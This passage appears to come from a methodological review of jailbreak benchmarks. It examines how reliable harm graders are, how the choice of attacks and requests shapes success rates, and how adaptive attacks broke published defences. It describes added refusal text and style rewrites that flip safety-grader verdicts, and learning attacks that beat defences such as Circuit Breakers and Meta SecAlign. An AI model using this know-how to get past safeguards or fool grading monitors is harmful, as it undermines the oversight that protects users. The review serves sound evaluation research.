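DeepSeek ranks as the most vulnerable of the five models when Llama Guard grades the responses, but as the least vulnerable under the GPT grader. The human labels support Llama Guard on this point. The GPT grader had no false positives on the DeepSeek sample, so its 13.4% agreement with the human labels means that it missed at least 86% of the responses that people considered harmful. On GPT-4.1-mini, it agreed with people 91.3% of the time. A researcher who had checked the grader only on that model would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have reported that DeepSeek was comparatively safe. The grader's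 error rates differ between these two models, as they did between models X and Y, but the difference here is larger.

### Graders that miss most of the harm

Early criticism of graders was mostly about false alarms, but more recent studies have found that some prompted models miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. In the table, precision is the share of a grader's "successes" that people confirm, and recall is the same as TPR. The paper doesn't list the success rates in the last column, but they follow from its other figures.

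| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Prompted Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same text could therefore have received a success rate of 3% or 53%. The prompted models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better prompts might have raised their recall.

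Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision, which removes the false positives. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, since 53% × 0.835 is about 44%, close to the human figure. But it doesn't correct for successes the grader misses, and it lowers the Qwen2.5-7B figure from 8.4% to 7.9%. Dividing by recall as well would restore the missed successes. Precision also depends on the share of responses that are true successes. The grader of model X, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, has a precision of 75% when half the responses are true successes, but only 25% when a tenth of them are. Precision measured on an old, weak model will therefore be too high for a new one that rarely complies.

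The style of a response can affect a grader even if the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories, and asked people to label the new versions. The human labels hardly changed. But on the story versions, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer and raised more false alarms. The HarmBench change amounts to 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain.

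Adding text can mislead graders even more. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless passages before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders until then, missed every harmful response. Gao put one sentence of refusal before harmful responses that the graders had correctly identified. The three prompted models then reversed between 39% and 88% of those verdicts, although the highest figure comes from only 16 responses. The HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%, but an automated search with access to its internal calculations found added text that changed 21 of 30 verdicts.

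These are deliberate tests of the graders, but ordinary jailbreaks can have similar effects by accident. An attack that asks for a story produces stories, and one that asks for a historical account produces something like an encyclopedia entry. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how much a grader can miss as a result. Bin Safi wrapped 100 harmful requests in nine kinds of attack and saved the 900 responses from each of two models. Eight language models, all given the same instructions, then classified every response as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish.

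The share of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. Of Gemma 3 12B's 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 compliant. Llama still agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the Gemma responses. Most of those responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise, so a grader could miss all 128 responses that Gemini labelled compliant and still have a fairly high agreement rate.

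Llama had labelled 96 of those 128 responses "evasion" and 32 "refusal". The instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction, role-play or a general overview without harmful detail, and the smaller graders seem to have applied the label to fiction even when it contained harmful detail. Gemini labelled 26 fictional responses from Qwen compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B agreed on none of them, while gpt-oss-20b agreed on all of them. Bin Safi found the same failure in four small models from different developers. Size alone doesn't explain it, since gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more responses compliant than a much larger model from the same release did. The better graders were either larger or wrote out some reasoning before answering, but the experiment didn't vary size and reasoning separately.

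Bin Safi recommends printing how many responses the grader put in each class, a check that needs no human labels. A grader that labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance deserves a closer look. Leaving out the three smallest of the original eight graders reduced the spread in compliance on the Qwen responses from a factor of 25 to a factor of two, which is still the difference between a rate of 12% and one of 25%.

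### Why some studies find good agreement

The most pessimistic result is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concludes that graders are on average only slightly better than chance at evaluating attacks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, plainly and with several kinds of attack, and had people label 6,642 of the responses. (The introduction gives 6,442, but the paper's separate counts add up to 6,642.) They then tested four graders on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The graders' overall accuracy was mostly between 51% and 59%. Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't help much. Combining the graders didn't help much either, because they often made the same mistakes.

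*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Mu tested six graders on two sets of labelled responses. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions, scores how well the response answers each one and combines the scores. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's instructions came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and graders that gave one overall verdict did worse.

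Both studies used the HarmBench classifier but selected responses differently, so the grader can't be the main reason for the difference. The classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set and on 90.1% of Gao's responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on responses to plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that a trained version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, to avoid paying people to label thousands of obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, people judged just 1,437 of these responses, or 22%, to be harmful. One grader had therefore already misjudged every harmless response in the sample, which made other graders likely to misjudge them too. Removing easy cases can lower a grader's measured accuracy. Suppose that a test has 1,000 responses, of which 700 are plain refusals that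 any grader gets right, and that a grader is correct on 55% of the other 300. Its accuracy is 86.5% on the whole test but would be 55% if the plain refusals were removed.

Removing refusals doesn't always have such a large effect. Mu's second set also had no refusals, and JADES still did very well on it. But those 330 responses all came from one model, and nobody had selected them for having fooled a grader. Only 73 were successes, so a grader that labelled every response a failure would have scored 78%. Mu also ran JADES on a model with 27 billion parameters, whereas the prompted graders that missed most of the harm in Gao's and Bin Safi's experiments had 3 to 9 billion. JADES's developers built the first set, which may favour their own idea of success, though JADES ranked first on both sets.

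Hard cases matter more to an attack success rate than their share of the responses suggests, because the rate counts only responses that the grader flagged. Even JADES's 5.8% false positive rate on Mu's first set would be a problem when testing a very safe model. If the true attack success rate was 2% and the grader caught every success, the expected measured rate would be 0.02 + 0.058 × 0.98, or 7.7%, almost four times the true rate. JADES would probably have a lower false positive rate on a model that nearly always refuses outright, but a tester would have to measure it.

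Attacks that search for a flagged response make the problem worse. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. They advise testers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which addresses the same weakness as the repeated checks by Monteuuis and colleagues.

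High overall agreement can also hide a weakness on one topic. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combines three automatic verdicts, and its grading matched human judgments on 89.0% of 600 responses. However, it missed 33% of the true successes in biology and only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a model's true success rate was 50% on both topics and there were no false positives, the leaderboard would show about 34% for biology and 44% for cybersecurity. The model would look better protected on biology only because the grading missed more successes there.

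### How often people agree with each other

Human labels contain mistakes too, which limits how accurate any grader can appear. If a person labels 10% of responses wrongly, a perfect grader will agree with that person only 90% of the time. Two such people, making independent mistakes, will agree on 82% of responses (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A majority vote of three such people is right about 97% of the time, so a perfect grader would still disagree with the panel on about 3% of responses.

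Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each call 20% of responses successes, they would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.81. The labellers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* had a kappa of 0.80. Bin Safi's labellers, who chose among six classes, had a kappa of 0.80 on the Qwen responses and 0.70 on the Gemma ones, with about 40 responses in each comparison. For Mu's first set, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.82. Some of the remaining gap between the best graders and the human labels may therefore come from disagreement among the labellers.

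Alterations that mislead a model grader can also mislead people. Two of Gao's labellers checked 80 altered responses for harmful content and disagreed on five. In two of those five, the added refusal had misled one of the labellers.

Other disagreements are about the labelling rules. Some responses in Bin Safi's collection answered the opposite of the request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when asked how to steal it. These responses aren't quite refusals, but they don't help a thief either. When Bin Safi classified them as evasions, Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate on the Qwen responses rose from 42.3% to 51.2%, and later label changes raised it to 58.7%. The share of responses labelled as compliance rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because the decisions were about whether a response was a refusal or an evasion. These changes in definition would have raised an attack success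 rate that counts every non-refusal by 16 points, but would have barely changed one that counts only harmful help.

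## Experiments that change the attacks and the requests

Testers who agree on a grader still have to choose which attacks to run and which requests to make. The attack success rate is an average over the attacks and requests they choose, and two careful teams can choose very different ones.

### The mix of attacks

Suppose a tester tries three families of attack on two more imaginary models, with these success rates:

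| | Role-play | Translation | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 40% |

A family that makes up a share w of the attack prompts and succeeds at rate r adds w × r to the total, so

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

| Shares of role-play, translation and search | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 37% | 37% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 58% | 34% |
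| 20%, 40%, 40% | 26% | 38% |

Each model behaves the same way in all three rows. A's rate minus B's is 0.9w₁ − 0.3, where w₁ is the share of role-play, so A looks worse when role-play makes up more than a third of the prompts and better when it makes up less. A tester who collected prompts from a forum full of role-play would rank the two models in the opposite order from one who mostly ran search software.

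Shares set to match how often real attackers use each family could differ between models, because attackers learn what works. If role-play succeeded nine times in ten on model A, people attacking A would soon use little else, and A and B would then need different shares.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* chooses its attacks more deliberately than most tests do. It sorts known single-message attacks into eight categories by how they work and implements at least one from each. It leaves one of its 12 attacks out of the results because the grader couldn't handle it. Each of the other 11 supplies about an eleventh of the attack prompts, so a category with two attacks counts twice as much as a category with one. The benchmark covers known methods well, but its weights come from the catalogue rather than from what attackers do.

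A tester can avoid weighting the attack families by counting a request as jailbroken if any attack works on it. The result then depends on whether the three families succeed on the same requests. For model B, it could be as low as 40% if they do and as high as 100% if they don't. For model A, it must be at least 90%. If the families succeed independently, the rates are 92% for A and 75% for B, whereas equal weights gave both models 37%.

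The rule for counting successes across several attacks made a large difference in a 2024 experiment. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. Against a defensive training method called DERTA, the best single attack succeeded on 35.0% of the requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 68.3%. Against another method, LAT, the figures were 5.8% and 10.0%. A seventh attack could have raised the second figure in each pair but not lowered it, so an "any attack" rate means little without the list of attacks used.

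### Models that look safer under attack

Adding attacks to a test can also change how real models rank. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that its safety rankings changed substantially when it added jailbreaks. Meta's Llama models looked robust to direct requests, but success rates against them rose at least several-fold under attack. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models sometimes fell.

In the MLCommons results for eight open models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 points. That overall figure describes neither the smaller models nor the larger ones well. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had an average increase of about 21 points, which implies an average change of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

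A model can show a negative effect without being robust. It may have failed to understand the rewritten request, or the grader may have made different mistakes on the two sets of responses. The model may also have refused because it recognised the style of a jailbreak. The MLCommons team points out that a developer can train a model to refuse prompts in that style even when they are harmless. Such a model would do well on a library of familiar attacks, and a tester would need harmless prompts in the same styles to find out why.

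The choice of attack settings is another source of bias. The MLCommons team tried each attack's documented variants on about 15 separate requests and three models, and kept the variants that succeeded most often. One of those three models, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, was later found to be among the eight under test, and had also helped write the prompts for one attack. This could have made it look more vulnerable than the others. The team calculated that removing that attack would lower the model's unsafe rate, R, by at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 30%, for example, the reduction would be at most 7 percentage points.

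Even for a single attack, the success rate depends on the code that runs it. Beyer and colleagues applied the automated search for added characters to Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests. They used several setups that a competent researcher might choose, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter for unusable characters and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt, and was 47% without one. With only 100 requests, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But on Llama 2 7B, mishandling one invisible space at the start of the response reduced the rate from 91% to 63%, which would make the model look safer or the attack look weaker.

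### Requests that break no rule

An attack's success is meaningful only if the request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether this was true of the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison of 17 attacks. Chu's group had written ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without an attack, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories.

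Many of the requests turned out to be harmless. The adult-content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work. In the politics category, Chouldechova and colleagues compared each request with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one of the ten requests would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless.

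Several of the borderline requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't include enough detail for the model to do it. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Llama 3 produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. This response probably didn't violate OpenAI's policy, which prohibited campaign material aimed at specific groups. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

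A model could therefore score 90% in this category while refusing the only request that clearly mattered. Chu's group reported a success rate above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. In their own rerun of these requests on Llama 2, described earlier, the rise from 31% to 83% still shows the effect of repetition, but both figures count some answers to harmless questions as successes.

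People can reasonably disagree about borderline requests, and developers have different policies. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping only requests that most or all developers would want their models to refuse. They note that AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 requests, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Their rule would make comparisons between developers fairer, but it would leave out harms that only some developers try to prevent.

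Filtering requests by how models respond also affects the score. The MLCommons team sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and discarded any prompt that produced fewer than two unsafe responses. They ranked the rest by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75 in each of 11 categories. Two people then chose 24 prompts from each 75, preferring short, clear ones that attacks could easily transform. Most models resist the resulting requests but some don't, which is useful for detecting the effect of an attack, but the 11.08% baseline partly reflects the filter. Requests that all 12 models handled safely were excluded, however dangerous they were. Each category also has equal weight, so defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction.

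### Copies and small samples

A collection can also contain fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of every pair of requests in AdvBench. More than 45% of the requests had a near-identical partner, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy. At a looser threshold, about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates. At the same looser threshold they made up 16% of its requests, over four times as many as in the mathematics sample used for comparison with HarmBench.

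Near-duplicate requests make a success rate look more precise than it is. If 520 requests are really 104 requests in five versions each, and a model always treats the five versions alike, the usual formula for 520 independent requests gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way for a success rate near 50%. The correct margin, based on 104 requests, is nearly 10 points. Near-duplicates also give some topics extra weight that no one chose.

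Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicate requests make models look safer than they are. This is true only if models refuse the duplicated requests more often than the others. That may well be the case for AdvBench, whose requests often contain openly incriminating phrases that attackers would avoid. But copies of a request that usually succeeds would raise the success rate instead.

Testing on a second collection of requests may not be an independent check, because the collections overlap. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and the other 55% are original. If a model does equally well on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, part of the agreement comes from the shared requests.

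Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to show how easily small test sets can mislead, reading the numbers off a published chart. The original researchers had concluded that o1 was better at both resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests, automatic grader | 87.5% resisted | 78.9% resisted | 0.4% |
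| 313 harmful requests, human check | 92% resisted | 90% resisted | 38% |
| 250 harmless prompts that look risky | 92.8% answered | 88.8% answered | 12% |

The public data therefore support only one of the two claims, and that one no longer holds when people check the grading. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original conclusion because the researchers who reached it also had larger private test sets. Their calculation is somewhat too cautious, since it treats the two models' results as coming from different requests. Comparing the models request by request could reveal smaller differences, but it requires the individual results, which a chart doesn't show.

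Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small sets. At its usual settings, the automated search for added characters runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, so a university group often can't run it on hundreds of requests. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack raises a success rate from near zero to 90%, but not to rank two models whose rates are close, because for rates near 50% the margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of 50 is about 20 points. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new collection include a small official subset for trying out ideas, with the full set required for main claims. Researchers who choose their own subset often don't explain how they chose it, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the older methods.

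### Attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far use fixed attacks, which stay the same for every model and defence. A 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues was an early demonstration of how much weakness such tests can miss. They paid experienced testers to talk to models protected by four defences through an ordinary chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and as many as three people tried the same request. Other people and a language model then checked the successes.

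The testers succeeded on 75.4% of requests against LAT, while no single automated attack had succeeded on more than 5.8%. They succeeded on 70.4% against CYGNET, a commercial model whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these two figures directly, because the developers used a different setup. The testers also succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR, a related defence from the same developers, although CYGNET had looked stronger under automated attack.

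Compared with the automated attacks, the experiment added human judgement, several turns of conversation and sometimes a second or third tester, so it is unclear how much the extra turns contributed by themselves. As described earlier, Broomfield and colleagues found similar average success rates whether they put the same content in one message or several.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against instructions hidden in documents. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12. The automated attacks propose a prompt, observe how the defended system responds, and use the result to produce better prompts. In one version, the attacking model itself learns from its successes.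 The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, and they checked successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the grader.

RR appears in both studies, since it is the method that Nasr and colleagues call Circuit Breakers. The same defence therefore has four very different success rates on HarmBench requests:

| Attacker | Success rate against RR |
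|---|---|
| Best of six fixed automated attacks | 5.4% |
| Any of the six | 8.3% |
| Up to three human testers per request | 51.7% |
| Automated attack that learns from the defence's responses | 100% |

The last figure comes from Nasr and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues, so differences in setup may explain part of the final rise from 5% to 100%, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

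Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows. MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, relies partly on a secret check. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the check, and 95% of the time with full details of the published method. Attacks on PIGuard, a filter that screens text before the model acts on it, succeeded 71% of the time, a lower rate than for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues don't rank the defences by these numbers, because they followed each defence's original test procedure and the procedures differ.

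Results on commercial models from 2026 are less one-sided. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports identical tests of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, with a more than hundredfold spread in the estimated cost of breaking them. In the full *AI Security Leaderboard* study, testers combined known techniques, both at random and with expert guidance, to look for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning a single technique that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as biology. They found none for the Claude and GPT models, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

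This is good evidence that some companies' safeguards had become much harder to break than the research defences of 2024 and 2025. But a technique that succeeded on 70% of the requests in every area would not have counted as universal, and neither would several techniques that each worked on a different part of the set. The "any attack" rate could therefore still be substantial. The finding also covers only attacks that the testers' method could produce.

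Other models from 2026 fail even when the attack isn't adapted to them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under one fixed technique.

### When developers train on the test

A public attack library is most informative before developers have used it. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques equally often, each succeeds 40% of the time on a model, and 20 of them are in a public library. Testing with the library gives a success rate of 40%, which is also the true average. The developer then trains the model to resist those 20 techniques, without affecting the other 80. The library now gives 0%, but the true average has fallen only to 32%, and it returns to 40% once attackers stop using the 20 techniques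 that no longer work.

The library measured the model correctly the first time because its 20 techniques were typical of all 100, but training against them made them untypical. This can happen without cheating, because collecting known attacks and training against them is a normal way to improve a model. Users benefit because fewer attacks work, but the score improves more than the model does.

Results so far mostly suggest that such training generalises poorly. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that rely on training against existing attacks. One of them, Meta SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test of hidden instructions, and their adaptive search raised it to 96%. They compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training gave lasting protection only if developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and then only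 against the kinds of attack they had used.

Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained against the automated search for added characters. It resisted other attacks with the same objective fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language. They also found signs that several defended models had learned to avoid the particular wording that many automated attacks try to elicit. These models assigned that wording an extremely low probability even in response to a harmless request. An attack that aims for that wording will fail on such a model even if the model would give the same harmful help in other words.

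Old attacks can also become less effective because newer models are less vulnerable. The MLCommons team could not always reproduce published success rates, partly, it says, because the original studies used older, more vulnerable models. But an attack library can stay current for open models, because developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that a fixed attack on such a model can work indefinitely once it is public.

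MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to prevent developers from training on them. Approved auditors can inspect the attacks, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. The requests are less protected because they come from a public practice set, though MLCommons plans to switch to a private one. Beyer and colleagues propose separate sets for training and testing, with new test requests every few months. A new set is harder to train against, but scores on it can't be compared with last year's scores on the old set unless someone runs last year's models on the new one.

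### Whether the worst case is more stable

One response is to report the highest success rate of any attack family instead of an average. Security researchers usually test a system against the strongest attacker, and Nasr and colleagues argue that language models should be tested the same way. In the example at the start of this section, the highest rate is 90% for model A and 40% for model B, however the families are weighted. Adding duplicate or weak attacks doesn't change it, and it accounts for attackers who abandon whatever fails.

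A tester sees only the worst result among the attacks tried. If the grading is correct, that result is a lower bound on the worst case, and it rises as attackers improve. RR's measured attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 100%. On a selected group of tests, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human figure counts a success by anyone in a large group, so it also depends on how many people took part.

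Tests also need to limit the attacker, because someone with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed on almost any request to a model that samples its responses. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with large computing resources, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. That standard is reasonable for a claim of security, but it is less useful for comparing models, because it produces attack success rates above 90% for most of the defences they tested, which leaves little difference between them.

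Image-recognition researchers could set a precise limit on attacks by stating how much an attacker might alter each pixel. Beyer and colleagues note that text has no agreed equivalent. A tester has to specify the attacker's time, money, knowledge and access instead. The worst case, like the average, is then a property of the model under those conditions.

Reporting the highest success rate among several attacks can also overstate the true rate when each attack is tested on few requests. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30% and are tested on 50 requests, each measured rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 42%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another, as the MLCommons team did when it chose its attack settings.

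The worst case is still the better measure for judging a claim that a defence works, because one strong attack is enough to refute it. A high success rate is also fairly stable, because if an attack succeeds on 95% of a sound set of requests, later attackers can do at least as well until someone changes the system. A low rate is less stable, because a stronger attack may raise it. As Nasr and colleagues point out, all such testing can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust. CYGNET's developers reported a 0% success rate, but people broke the defence when they were given half an hour to talk to the model.

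## Statistical analyses of scores across many models

The experiments described so far mostly compared a few models and changed one condition at a time. Some researchers have instead given the same tests to many models and checked whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Many of the scores are closely related, which would not happen if each score reflected only the details of its own test. This is the best evidence yet for a stable property, although most of it comes from plain harmful requests rather than attacks.

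### How item response theory works

A raw score treats all requests alike, so a model that refuses 90 of 100 easy requests gets the same score as one that refuses 90 of 100 hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. In a safety test, the test-takers are language models, the questions are requests, and a safe response counts as a right answer.

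In the two-parameter version, each model has an ability, θ, and each request has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. Then

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the request's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. The request's discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If a request has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, then for a model with an ability of 1, a(θ − b) is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the chance of a safe response is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The table also includes a less able model and a less discriminating request of the same difficulty.

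| | Request with a = 2 | Request with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 56% |
| Model with ability 0 | 27% | 44% |

The request with a discrimination of 2 separates the two models well, and the other barely does. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every request the same discrimination.

Researchers usually fit the formula to one response per model and request, so 73% describes how models of that ability tend to do on requests like this one, not how one model does over repeated attempts. The remaining 27% is therefore not a per-request success probability and can't be used in the formula for K attempts.

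The formula also assumes that a more able model is more likely to respond safely to every request. The imaginary models A and B in the previous section don't fit this assumption, because A was weaker against role-play and B was weaker against translation and automated search. A formula would need at least two abilities to describe both models.

Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many abilities could explain the scores on a set of tests. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, then look for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations. Suppose pupils' marks in algebra and geometry rise and fall together, and so do their marks in French and Spanish, but the mathematics marks are only weakly correlated with the language marks. Two factors would then describe the four subjects well. The share of variance explained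 is the proportion of the differences between pupils that is preserved when two factor scores replace the four marks. Factor analysis identifies which tests have correlated scores, but researchers still have to name the factors and work out why the scores are correlated.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied these methods to eight public safety benchmarks. For each of 5,255 items, they collected one response per model from up to 192 models, at temperature zero. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates, and ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

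One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single "safety" ability fitted the data badly. The team chose three factors, but some of their statistical criteria supported two, and they are confident only that there are at least two.

| Name given to the factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (in the opposite direction) | Language models |
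| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score for TruthfulQA, a classifier for Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The result that best supports a stable property is the correlation of 0.89 between models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. The benchmarks use different requests and graders, yet models that refuse more on one tend to refuse more on the other, which is the convergent validity described in the first section. The rewritten requests in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark fall on the same factor, so models that refuse plain requests also tend to resist at least one kind of fixed attack.

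However, models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Much of what HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure therefore seems to be a general tendency to refuse, which system prompts also changed most easily in the signal-detection experiments. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran one small model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 system prompts and found attack success rates from 22% to 80%.

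The opposing directions also make averages less reliable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight scores unadjusted, 25 randomly chosen items reproduced the resulting ranking of models with a correlation of 0.65. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the correlation rose to 0.82, a larger improvement than they got from any method they tried for choosing better items.

### Why scores might move together

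AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, but neither falls on the same factor as HarmBench. AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a set of health requests (correlation 0.58). "Contextual harm" is an odd name for that factor, because AdvBench requests are blunt and often openly incriminating. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

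The groupings could also reflect how the benchmarks are graded. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use phrase matching, and all four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language models as graders. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose marks on both phrase-matched tests, so the two scores would correlate regardless of what the tests measured. Grading errors shared across benchmarks could also strengthen the negative correlations, since a grader that mistook a model's refusals for answers would lower that model's HarmBench score and raise its OR-Bench-Hard score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not validated constructs. Regrading all the responses with several graders would show how many of the groupings still appear.

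Grading probably doesn't explain most of the agreement about which models are vulnerable. Helm and colleagues graded 79 models with both a list of refusal phrases and a prompted language model, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.86. This fits the earlier finding that changing the grader usually affects rankings less than rates.

The models are also related. Of the 192, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen series, and many others were different sizes or updates of the same product. Related models often share training data, so 134 models provide less evidence than 134 unrelated ones would. The list also includes no full-size GPT-5 model and no Anthropic model after the 4.5 generation, so the factors may not describe the best-protected products of late 2026.

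Scores may also reflect general capability. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch model to the responses of 172 language models on 22 datasets, covering both abilities and safety. They tested it by predicting held-out responses. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy was 0.83 with one ability per model across all datasets and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. A single general ability therefore predicted responses nearly as well, though much of the accuracy came from estimates of question difficulty rather than estimates of the models' abilities.

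### Shorter tests

If several hundred requests measure one or two abilities, most of them are redundant. Item response theory gives a formula for how much a request adds to the estimate of a model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

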